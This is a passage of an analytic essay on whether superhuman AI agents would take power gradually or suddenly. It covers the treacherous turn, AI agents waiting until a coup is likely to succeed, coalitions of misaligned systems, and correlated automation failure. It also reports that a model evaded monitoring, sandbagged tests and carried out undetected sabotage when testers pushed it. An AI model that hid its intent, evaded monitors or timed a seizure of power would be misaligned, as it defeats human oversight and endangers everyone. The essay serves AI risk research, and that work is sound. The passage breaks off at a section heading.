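In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the law so that AI agents have more to lose. Under present law, companies own their AI systems. If a system shares 40 percent of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. A capable system that expects this has a strong reason to resist, and its resistance gives humans a further reason to shut it down. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both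 would be better off at peace.

A threat of punishment wouldn't help much, because a system that already expects to be shut down has little to fear from a fine. Humans and the AI could agree not to attack each other, but if the AI broke the agreement and won, nobody would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right against shutdown would be enough. A more generous right would burden humans more, so AI agents would expect humans to abandon it when it became inconvenient.

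They would instead allow agents to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. They illustrate the value of contracts with a sale. Each side gets 3 if the buyer pays and the seller delivers, and 1 if neither does. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods without paying, or a seller who takes the money without delivering, gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Both have a reason to cheat, so no sale takes place. If a court compensates the victim and makes the cheat pay the costs, each ends up with 2 when only one of them performs. Each side then does better by keeping the bargain, whatever the other does.

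One sale is too small to prevent a war, but billions of sales over many years might be worth more than anything an agent could seize. In the bargaining model, the value of future trade adds to the cost of fighting. In the earlier example, a rise to 0.8 moved 50 and fighting cost 20, which left a gap of 30. If peaceful trade after the shift would add more than 30 to what the two sides have to divide, a settlement becomes possible again. Goldstein also notes that a rising power with a productive trading relationship may have less reason to demand new terms.

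The same rights would let agents buy computers, hire people and pay for research, which could increase their chance of winning a war. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that agents would use contracts to gain power, but expect the rights to reduce risk overall, partly because courts could take away the agents' property. In the model, the rights help if the value of trade grows faster than the agents' advantage in a war. Nobody has evidence yet about which would grow faster.

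Salib and Goldstein think political rights such as voting are probably unnecessary for peace. Goldstein is more open to them in his own paper, where he suggests citizenship for AI systems or a democratic AI state as ways to reduce the chance of war. He also suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities, which would directly limit the shift in power.

### Whether humans would have enough to offer

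Trade protects humans only while they have something the agents want. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could make this last longer than many people expect. Suppose that in an hour an AI agent can either do $1,000 worth of research or write 100 routine reports. Each report it writes costs it $10 worth of research, so it gains by paying a person less than $10 to write one. A person who writes two reports an hour could earn almost $20 an hour, despite being far worse than the agent at both kinds of work.

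That wage depends on agents being scarce. If anyone can run another copy for $1 an hour, 100 reports cost $1, and the two reports a person writes in an hour are worth two cents. Comparative advantage implies that both sides can still gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage, and nobody can live on two cents an hour. Agents might also raise the price of the land and energy that people need. Shortages of computer chips or electricity could keep human labour valuable for a while, and people who owned shares or land could live on the income from them if the law continued to protect their property.

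AI agents might also settle with one another and exclude humans, a possibility that the two-sided model leaves out. Suppose two groups of AI agents each control 45 percent of the world's wealth and humans control 10 percent. A war between the groups would be ruinous for both. If they could take the human share together at a cost of 1 percent each, each would gain a net 4 percent. The losses from a war would deter the groups from fighting each other but would not protect humans.

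A defender of the gradual view could reply that agents who robbed humans would set a precedent dangerous to themselves. Newer agents would eventually overtake them, so they would have good reason to keep a rule that the strong may not rob the weak. This would protect humans if the agents needed a single rule for everyone, but they might instead write one that protected only agents. Human law already lets corporations, but not cows, own property, and Salib and Goldstein themselves cite factory farming as evidence that people rarely grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice.

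Their reason for not relying on a right against shutdown also raises a problem for human property. They think AI agents would doubt that humans would respect any right that did humans more harm than good. Once agents were stronger, humans would have the same reason to doubt that agents would respect human property, unless trade with humans or the stability of the law was worth more to the agents than the property. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Congress took the land in 1877, after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation in 1980, but the Sioux have refused the money and still want the land.

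Weak groups often keep their property. Pensioners could not defend their savings by force, but younger people have reasons to protect them, because they expect to grow old and many of them love someone who is already old. Luxembourg could not defeat its neighbours, but they benefit from trade and stable borders. AI agents would not grow old, so human pensions and property would have to depend more on trade, on the agents' interest in a stable legal system, or on developers having given the agents goals that include human welfare.

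## The case that gradual growth can end in a sudden seizure of power

An AI agent that does best by trading while it is weak may do better by using force once it is strong. *Treacherous Turn*, a short forum article, places a threshold between the two. Below it, an agent may seem to care about other people's interests because it gains from cooperating with them. Above it, the agent can take what it wants and resist shutdown. Capability can rise gradually past such a threshold, as the number of foreign soldiers did in the city with the home guard. People who expect a sudden seizure of power add that a group that is growing stronger has reason to wait until it expects to win.

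### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes a scenario in which AI gradually spreads into vehicles, factories and weapons. A driverless truck crashes, and a military drone fires at civilians. Smarter systems have fewer such accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a general AI in an isolated environment, find that it behaves better as it gets smarter, and release it. The AI cooperated while it was weak, but it strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

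The conclusion about trucks is right because their accidents come from poor judgement. But a misaligned agent that misbehaves during a test also shows poor judgement, because it gives itself away. Greater intelligence would reduce both kinds of mistake, so the safety record would improve whether or not the agent shared its developers' goals.

An agent that seizes power need not have planned to do so in advance. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by being helpful and earning money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realize that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. A search for hostile plans during those years would have found none. If the AI were still too weak to do this when it had the idea, it might hide the idea until nobody could stop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025)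 describes the same reasoning in an AI that could tamper with the record of its own rewards. Humans would shut it down if they found out, so it would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking control.

If this is right, good behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions. Suppose observers think a group of agents is equally likely to be trustworthy or misaligned. If every misaligned group would behave well for four years, the observers learn nothing from four years of good behaviour, and the probability of misalignment stays at 50 percent. If half of all misaligned groups would have given themselves away by then, it falls to 33 percent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many misaligned groups would wait.

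### Four quiet years

Suppose a group of misaligned agents would have a 10 percent chance of taking control if it tried this year. Its chance rises by 20 points a year, reaching 90 percent in the fifth year, and it acts only when its chance is above 80 percent. Observers see four quiet years, then an attempt in the fifth that will probably succeed, even though the group's chance grew no faster that year than before.

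The 80 percent threshold comes from what the agents would give up by fighting. Say that victory is worth 100 to them, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and carrying on within the law is worth 80. They do better by fighting when:

chance of success × 100 > 80

If lawful life were worth only 40, the agents would act in the third year, with a 50 percent chance of success, but if it were worth 95, they would not act in any of the five years. The contracts and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would raise the threshold in this way, as long as they didn't also raise the agents' chance of success.

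Developers might also raise the threshold by making the agents more averse to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by the research organization Forethought, suggests training agents to prefer a safe, modest gain to a gamble on a huge one. An agent that valued a guaranteed 1 percent of the world's resources almost as highly as owning everything would rebel only if it were nearly certain to win. Humans could often persuade such an agent not to rebel by offering it a modest share of resources. An agent indifferent to risk would turn down the 1 percent as soon as its chance of taking everything rose above 1 percent. Forethought is cautiously optimistic about the training, partly because risk aversion is easy to reward accurately.

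The threat of shutdown can give an agent a reason to confront humans now rather than wait. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), an agent weighs the chance that humans will shut it down against a one-time penalty for confronting them. If its future rewards are worth 100 and the chance of shutdown is 30 percent, its expected loss from shutdown is 30, so it would accept a penalty of 20 but not 40. The model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which means the agent has no reason to build up strength first. The model therefore applies best to an agent that has already finished doing so.

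### Many systems failing at once

Bostrom's story concerns one AI, but in *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes something similar happening across many systems in a society that already depends on them. Developers search through huge numbers of possible programs and keep the ones that perform well. A program that seeks influence for its own sake would also perform well, because doing a job properly is a good way to gain influence while humans are in charge. Christiano worries mainly about this kind of selection, and less about an AI working out that influence would help it reach a goal its designers specified.

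The early failures are small. Hanson's critical reply on Overcoming Bias, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, quotes Christiano's examples of an automated company that takes the money and runs and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources. People fix such problems and go on automating. Eventually society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might set it off. Some systems malfunction, and the disruption spreads the malfunction to others. The influence-seeking systems then stop cooperating, because they have more to gain from their position after the breakdown than from their standing with the old institutions.

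Correlated failures can cancel the benefit of having many safeguards. Suppose that three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. If they share one weakness and always fail together, the figure is 10 percent, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai, two philosophers and AI researchers at German universities, argue that layers of AI safety methods protect people only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment.

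The researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording hid how violent the outcome would be, since AI systems in conflict with humanity would end up controlling the armies. Christiano accepted that there had been a miscommunication, but still thought it accurate to say that military leaders might issue an order and find it ignored. He also expected the failure to come before machines could defeat a united humanity, because humanity would not be united and there are easier ways to lose control than losing a straightforward war. Anyone watching only for the point when AI could win such a war would therefore be looking too late. His median expectation, though, was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

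Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a breakdown, and so would have reason to police one another. Every world leader could in principle launch a coup on the same day, and civilization might not recover, but he said this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that leaders of rich democracies don't launch coups because a coup would let them do little that they can't do already. AI systems might have much more to gain, he argued, because they could take property that humans still owned, or act before humans organized to take power back. He also thought such a breakdown didn't require strong coordination, and cited the many Chinese commanders who became warlords in the early twentieth century.

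Ngo answered that coordination would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. When he reread the essay a year later, he found the scenario vague and became less confident in it. It left unclear whether the systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop humans from dealing with them one at a time.

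Hanson raised an economic objection on Overcoming Bias. Economists have written extensively about how agents, such as managers and lawyers, can exploit knowing more than the people they work for. The extra income agents gain this way is called an agency rent. According to *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Hanson took Christiano to fear that more capable AI would collect such large rents that its employers would end up worse off than before, and he thought this fear didn't fit the economic literature. His objection is reasonable for the years before the breakdown but weaker for the breakdown itself, because a dishonest manager still answers to courts and police, while the systems Christiano describes no longer do.

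### An army of ordinary workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that roughly human-level AI systems could be enough to seize power if there were very many of them, whereas some other accounts assume an AI far more intelligent than any person. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and that takes far more computing power to train than to run. Using estimates from a report by Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

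That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, over a hundred times the active and reserve members of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each computer, so their number might soon reach billions. The estimate depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If each needed ten times as much as he assumed, the first group would number tens of millions.

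Karnofsky assumes that the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why they would do so for later. His argument therefore supports the conditional claim that if enough human-level agents worked together against us, they could win. He admits that humans could try to switch off the computers, but judges that a large population of AI systems would probably find some way to protect itself. The calculation about numbers doesn't establish this.

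A balance of power between companies and governments that each have their own AI helps when the owners are rivals and their systems stay loyal to them. Many people expect it to protect humanity, but Karnofsky argues that it wouldn't help if the systems were willing to coordinate with each other. The important comparison would then be between the total number and resources of AI systems and those of humans. Carlsmith also counts the combined power of misaligned systems. In May 2022 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at more than 10 percent.

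### When combined power crosses a threshold

In an online discussion of continuous progress, one participant described how people could build up such a population without making any single reckless decision. In this scenario, developers find it easy to build misaligned superhuman AI systems and very hard to build aligned ones. No single system can beat humanity and the other systems together, so each mostly follows instructions and makes money for its owner. Each additional system adds a little risk. At some point that is hard to predict, the misaligned systems together hold enough power to win. The participant expected a "phase transition" at that point, from human control of the world to control by a coalition of misaligned AI systems. The term comes from physics, where it describes changes such as steadily cooling water turning to ice.

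The participant called the build-up a tragedy of the commons, meaning that each owner gets the profit while everybody shares the risk. For example, if one more system earns its owner $1 billion and raises the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, expected damage rises by $10 billion. An owner who would bear 1 percent of that, or $100 million, still gains by going ahead. If a hundred owners do the same, together they earn $100 billion and add about $1 trillion in expected damage.

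Another participant doubted that the starting point was stable. If people could build superhuman systems and had an easy, reliable way to tell whether one was misaligned, they could probably learn to build an aligned one by trial and error. But the participant thought people could easily end up without such a test, and might then suspect that most of their systems were misaligned without knowing which.

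The engineered psychopaths in Barnett's example would create the same kind of threshold if they waited until they held enough senior posts to act together. However, their numbers would increase more slowly, because each of them would take years to grow up.

### How one person can decide a riot

Karnofsky compares a takeover with civil wars and revolutions, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to coordinate and succeed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of such behaviour in 1978. In it, each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person will join.

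Suppose that 100 people will each join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and that their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the next person, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first person, and the riot would end with one participant.

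The two crowds are almost identical. Their average thresholds are 49.50 and 49.51, and a survey of their attitudes would not show that one was about to riot. Slow change could turn the second crowd into the first by making one member slightly bolder, and the number of rioters would then jump from 1 to 100. In Granovetter's model, a riot doesn't require a meeting or a leader, because people only have to see how many others have joined. If AI systems could observe one another's behaviour, a willingness to rebel might spread in a similar way. Each additional rebel would raise the others' chance of success, so more of them would prefer to fight.

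The same sensitivity can work in humanity's favour. If the person with threshold 30 had a threshold of 31, the riot would stop at 30 people. A few reliable systems in the right places might therefore stop a rebellion, though this crowd is unusually fragile because it has only one person at each threshold. In a crowd with two people at each threshold from 0 to 49, the other 99 would still riot if any one person stayed at home. Speed also matters, because the police could stop a slow riot at the beginning. If each person in the first crowd took a day to decide, the riot would take more than three months to reach full size, compared with less than two minutes if each took a second.

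### Agents that expect to be replaced

This argument assumes that agents can safely wait before trying to seize power. The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that many could not. Further training might change an agent's goals, or its developers might replace it with a better model. The agent would have to weigh this "goal decay" against its improving chance of success, which implies a best time to act. An agent might try to seize power while still worse than humans at many tasks, and such an attempt would be much easier to defeat.

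To see how much this matters in the five-year example, suppose that the agents have the same probability of losing their opportunity each year, and that they care only about their overall chance of taking control. If they plan to act in a given year, that chance is the probability that they still have the opportunity then, multiplied by the probability that they would succeed.

| Yearly risk of losing the opportunity | Best year to act | Chance of success that year |
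|---|---|---|
| Below 22% | Fifth | 90% |
| 22–29% | Fourth | 70% |
| 29–40% | Third | 50% |
| 40–67% | Second | 30% |
| Above 67% | First | 10% |

A monthly risk of 5 percent adds up to about 46 percent a year, so agents facing it would do best to act in the second year. Competition has a similar effect. If the number of equally strong rivals doubled every year and only one could end up in control, each agent's chance of being that one would halve every year. It would again do best to act in the second year, when its chance against humans was only 30 percent.

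Bostrom had already partly answered this by noting that an AI might not mind being replaced if it expected its developers to give the next system similar goals. It might even malfunction on purpose, in a way that led the engineers who examined it to trust its successor more. If three-quarters of replacements share the old agent's goals, a 46 percent yearly risk of replacement means only an 11.5 percent yearly risk of losing the goal, and waiting until the fifth year is best again. *Wouldn’t weak AI agents provide warning?*, another forum post, suggests that developers could keep goals from carrying over by making modest changes to each model's structure and random starting point. That would work if goals depend heavily on such details, but it would do little if they depend mainly on training data and methods that every new model shares.

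Agents might also misjudge when to act. In the discussion under *Can the AI afford to wait?*, one commenter expected some early systems to rebel too soon and others to wait too long. Another commenter thought that any system with more than about a 5 percent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be fairly rational. The first commenter replied that a system could understand the world well and still reason badly about its own future goals, because nothing in its training had selected for that skill.

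An agent that is running out of time also has peaceful options. One commenter suggested that it could openly argue for its values, hoping its writings would keep influencing people after its developers deleted it. This would show the developers that its values differed from theirs, and they could respond.

### Agents with different goals

Misaligned agents might disagree with one another as much as with humans. If only one goal can prevail, every other agent is a rival, and helping to defeat humanity may only lead to an earlier fight among the winners. Suppose that ten equally strong agents with different goals have a 90 percent chance of defeating humanity together, after which one of them takes everything, so each starts with a 9 percent chance of taking everything. An agent indifferent to risk would refuse to join if living lawfully were worth more than 9 percent as much to it as total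 control. It might do better by reporting the plot, which would remove nine rivals and earn the humans' trust.

The agents could improve their prospects by agreeing to share the gains, but they would need a way to enforce the agreement. Wei Dai suggested that AI systems might merge their goals or become copies of one another, which would let them avoid the coordination problems that humans face. A coalition would also be easier to form in Karnofsky's scenario, because the hundreds of millions of workers would all be copies of one trained system. Experiments are needed to find out whether copies would cooperate. A world with many different developers and training methods would probably be safer in this respect than one that ran mostly on a single model.

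Agents with different goals could also cooperate for a while if they all wanted the same thing from humans, such as an end to retraining. Such an alliance might soon collapse, but if it had already removed humans from power, its collapse would not return power to them.

### Whether impatient agents would give warning

If some agents act too early, people should see failed attempts before a successful one. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* predicts that systems at around 70 to 120 percent of human ability will try harmful plans that mostly fail. One attempt might kill 100,000 people, and the author hopes such a tragedy would at least frighten the world into caution. The author also sees a sizable chance that development would skip this range, going quickly from 25 percent of human ability to 300 percent.

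Early attempts to seize power are a useful warning only if they fail and people respond. If five systems each made an independent attempt with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 41 percent. If people stopped deploying such systems after the first failure, the risk would stay at 10 percent. A failed attempt that did little damage would not be a critical try.

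The response could also make the remaining danger harder to see. Suppose that developers run 100 misaligned systems, of which 60 are impatient and misbehave within a year. The developers replace those 60, but they don't understand the underlying fault, so the new systems are also misaligned and 60 percent of them are impatient. The number of incidents falls from 60 in the first year to 36 in the second, 22 in the third and 13 in the fourth. The number of patient misaligned systems rises from 40 to 87 over the same period, even though the developers seem to be solving the problem. If the first incidents had taught the developers enough to make every replacement trustworthy, only the original 40 would remain.

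The writer whose post prompted the phase-transition comment thought people would learn in this way. He expected some rebellions to fail before any succeeded, and developers to correct later systems in response. He counted a system that could hide its intentions indefinitely as having already succeeded. Another participant asked which alignment failures would become easy to fix once researchers could reproduce them, and could not think of any current research on such a problem. If developers only patched the behaviour they had seen, an agent could look for the nearest behaviour they had not yet forbidden.

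## How far AI systems resemble engineered humans

Engineered people and AI agents could both gain influence through ordinary work and later use it against everyone else. They differ in how fast they multiply and mature, what they need from others, and how much control their makers keep. Most of these differences would make it easier for AI to seize power suddenly. The main exception is that developers can inspect and retrain an AI system, which nobody can do to a person.

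### Copying and growing up

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run many copies at once. Karnofsky estimates that the computers used to train a model are enough to run a great many copies of it.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that computers perform) over 100 days. That is 8.64 million seconds, so the hardware performs about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. If one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to work at human speed, then once training ends the same hardware can run:

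5.8 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹⁴ ≈ 580,000 copies

The copies could work all 168 hours of the week, which would make them equal to about 2.4 million people working 40 hours each. The result depends heavily on how much computation a copy needs:

| FLOP a second per copy | Copies | Equivalent in 40-hour workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.8 million | 24 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 580,000 | 2.4 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 58,000 | 240,000 |

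The calculation assumes that the chips run copies as efficiently as they train models, that the developer doesn't need them to train its next model, and that each copy can do a skilled person's job. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies is much higher mainly because he assumed a much larger training run. The hardware in the example is realistic. OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the imagined training run used 100,000 chips, each chip could then run about six copies.

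For 580,000 engineered adults to start work in 2050, they would have to be born by about 2030. Money might be a smaller obstacle than time. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who compared the two routes to superhuman intelligence in November 2025, assumed that each engineered birth would cost about $100,000. At that price, 580,000 births would cost $58 billion, excluding food and schooling. But he expected the technology to take 15 to 30 years to reach wide use, and the children would then have to grow up.

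AI systems can be copied and mature quickly, so a large population of able agents could appear within months. This supports the view that the transition would be sudden. Quick maturity also helps developers correct mistakes. They can train a system, find a fault and train another within a year, while a researcher studying how a genetic change affects adult character would have to wait about two decades for each result.

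### Speed of thought

The speed of an AI system is partly a setting that customers can pay to raise, whereas no employer can pay to make an employee think four times as fast. OpenAI sells an "Ultrafast" mode that generates text up to 4.5 times faster than its standard mode, according to a Russian news report, The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). New models can also be faster than old ones at the same work. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on simulated computer tasks and scored 72.6 percent, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7 percent.

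A developer could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. If ten times the computation made a copy think ten times as fast, the hardware in the example would run 58,000 copies, and each would do ten months of human thinking in a month. The speedup is limited because many steps of a calculation have to wait for the previous step.

An agent's speed most strengthens the case for a sudden transition where the work consists of thinking, such as planning an attack or writing software. Speed helps much less where the agent has to wait for a factory to be built or for seats in parliament to come up for election. An agent that gained power only by lawful means would spend much of its time waiting for people to act.

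### Whether AI has a moment of creation

The release of GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case, whether or not Astra counts as superhuman, because OpenAI documented many of the steps.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) described Astra as an "upcoming" model. Staff were already testing it, and the company paused internal activities that did not meet its new security rules. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High" on its scale of cybersecurity risk. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It may have had this ability for weeks before OpenAI was sure of it.

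The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organizations. Paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, while only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that use inside the company had also been restricted before it was widened. The release date depended on events as well as the model's abilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was delayed by some weeks, partly because the company paused its work after other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

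OpenAI was already working on Astra's successors before it released Astra. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back one of these, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the weights at different stages of training, and someone could run each one as a model. A released model's name can also cover several versions. OpenAI warns that its published scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first launched.

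OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra was AGI. People would probably find it just as hard to agree on an exact date for the first superhuman agent.

AI systems resemble engineered humans in having no clear moment of creation, but people would have far less time to respond during the change. Only 75 days separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, while several decades would pass between the birth of the first engineered human and the first major scientific prize won by one. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law gains little if a transition takes six months instead of one day.

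### Many agents with the same weights

Every engineered person would have a different genome and upbringing, while all 580,000 copies in the example share one set of weights. Suppose that each of 1,000 engineered people has an independent 1 percent chance of growing up dangerous. About ten of them will, and the other 990 can help to stop them. Now suppose that 1,000 AI agents run on a single model, which has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. The average number of dangerous agents is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance that none of them is dangerous and a 1 percent chance that all of them are.

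Millidge thinks AI has an advantage because developers have to get only one set of weights right, whereas society would have to bring up every enhanced person well. A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge by a writer known as KH, would accept 1 percent of enhanced humans being psychopaths, because the rest could deal with them. But the commenter thought AI systems are so easy to change and copy that one careless project could ruin things for everyone.

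Both points are correct. Sharing weights makes complete success and complete failure more likely, and makes it less likely that a decent majority will restrain a dangerous minority. Seizing power requires many agents to fail together, so this difference from engineered humans supports the sudden view if the copies would also cooperate.

Lawyers and insurers face the same problem, which Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studies in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). When many AI entities run on one model, a single defect can cause harm through all of them at once. An insurer can't spread that risk by covering more entities, just as it can't spread flood risk by insuring more houses in the same valley.

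Engineered people would be less independent of one another than the example assumes. If every clinic used the same faulty genetic predictor, a whole generation could shift towards a harmful trait. But another participant in the discussion of KH's post estimated that the genetic effects clinics can currently use account for only about 20 percent of differences in IQ. Other genes, upbringing and chance account for the rest, so siblings chosen with the same predictor would still turn out quite different.

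### What each needs from other people

Engineered people need the same air, food and medicine as everyone else, which KH argues would protect the rest of us without anyone intending it. It would be hard for them to make the environment unlivable for others, and a law protecting the parents of a brilliant child from losing their property to manipulation would also protect the Amish. Enhanced people would also remain expensive to create, so KH expects a person with an IQ of 100 to stay employable for a long time, a protection that cheap copies of AI workers would remove.

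AI systems also depend on people, who still build and repair most of what supplies their electricity and chips. Agents that removed humans from power before being able to replace these workers might soon stop running. This supports the gradual view, but only until robots or other machines can do this work. Dependence also doesn't guarantee good treatment, since slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved.

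### Legal status

An engineered child would be a legal person from birth, while today's AI systems are property. An owner can stop, examine or retrain a system without a court's permission, which makes mistakes easier to correct. But Barnett argues, as do Salib and Goldstein, that a system that is property has little to lose by breaking the law.

American states are considering different approaches. Delaware's legislature will consider a bill for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" after it returns in January 2027. The law firm Fasken explains in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) that such a company could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, with an AI agent as manager and no human staff. A person or another company would still hold the equity. The agent would therefore control assets without owning them, so it would have practical power but little of the personal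 stake in the law that Salib and Goldstein want it to have. In Kentucky, a lawmaker has requested a bill stating that AI cannot be a person. According to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, she wants to stop criminals from blaming their software.

Even if AI agents became legal persons, the law could let people act earlier against a suspicious agent than against a suspicious engineered human. Alexander and Simon's *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that US law could allow the authorities to suspend a dangerous AI system that had a person's rights, as long as they stored its weights and current state so that it could resume later. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Imprisoning an engineered human takes away years that a court can't give back, so it needs much stronger grounds. Acting earlier against an AI agent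 would still require the practical means to switch it off.

### Inspecting and retraining the agent

Millidge's main argument is that aligning highly enhanced humans looks harder than aligning AI. Developers choose what an AI system learns from. They can read the reasoning it writes down, examine its internal activity, pause it, restore an earlier version and try different training on different copies. Parents and teachers can do almost none of this. We also already know that humans have selfish drives, that clever sociopaths can plot, and that power tends to corrupt people. Millidge points out that if a tenth of an enhanced generation turned out to be planning a takeover, nobody could restore earlier versions of them, so society would have to imprison them or do something worse.

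The value of this advantage depends on whether inspection works on an agent that is hiding something. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought (the reasoning a model produces before it answers) and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors didn't catch.

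Those results show what Astra could do when instructed, so they don't show that it wanted to deceive anyone. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But fewer flags are less reassuring when a model has become better at avoiding them. OpenAI later cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

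Millidge's comparison still holds, since no one can read a teenager's reasoning at all. It gives the gradual view some support that engineered humans could not provide. That support is weakest in the case critics care about most, an agent that can recognize a test and pass it.

### Whether similar minds have similar values

KH agrees that the AI route has some advantages but would much rather spend at least the next hundred years making humans more capable. KH's central argument assumes that an entity's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is made, and that humans who grow up in present societies have pretty good values. If both are true, slightly modified humans in slightly modified societies should also have pretty good values. KH compares the human route to a person becoming smarter by taking a course in linear algebra or changing one gene, and the AI route to replacing that person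 with a new mind built largely from scratch.

KH adds that human enhancement would be slow compared with the speed of human thought, so people and governments could consider each step. It would also be limited, because brains can't grow much larger and the gene pool contains only so many variants that raise intelligence. KH lists only the advantages of human enhancement and doesn't weigh them against those of AI.

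Millidge disputes that humans have special access to good values. He thinks people learn their morals mainly through language and culture, which AI systems can also learn from, and that language models already understand morality well. He also doubts that human values would remain good after a great change, since most past societies would see our present values as a moral decline.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, sides with KH. Their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes humans as "pre-aligned" in a way that AI systems are not. Modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as other people, whereas an AI trained to sound human could have very different motives. Millidge's evidence about language models doesn't settle this, because a system could understand honesty without being honest, as a con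 artist does.

Some of the disagreement comes from imagining different degrees of enhancement. Millidge considers populations whose IQs might reach 300 or more. MIRI wants researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann, and KH discusses people who are only somewhat modified. If values change smoothly with a mind's design, small changes are fairly safe but large ones may not be, so KH could be right about a gain of 50 IQ points and Millidge about a gain of 200.

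MIRI says companies must stop developing frontier AI before turning to human enhancement, not try to outrun AI with it. It expects that the enhanced researchers could need years or decades for their work on AI safety. On that view, engineered humans are useful partly because they would arrive slowly and resemble us. If MIRI is right about AI motives, one of the main reasons to expect a peaceful transition with engineered humans doesn't apply to AI.

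### Which parts of the comparison survive

AI agents could gain influence as engineered people would, by doing useful work for employers and governments that choose to rely on them. In both cases, people would probably not agree on the day superhumans arrived. The comparison is therefore good evidence that superhuman agents would not necessarily take charge suddenly. However, a lawful rise by either group could also end in a coup.

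The comparison with engineered humans is poor evidence that people would have decades to react to superhuman AI. Engineered humans would take decades to grow up and advance in their careers, but AI would allow that much time only if adoption were slow or people deliberately held systems back. We also can't assume that most AI agents would be decent because most people are, since a single fault could affect every copy. Developers could make up for some of these disadvantages by inspecting, suspending and retraining the agents, but they would need to do so before the agents were able to resist.

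## Whether AI capability grows smoothly

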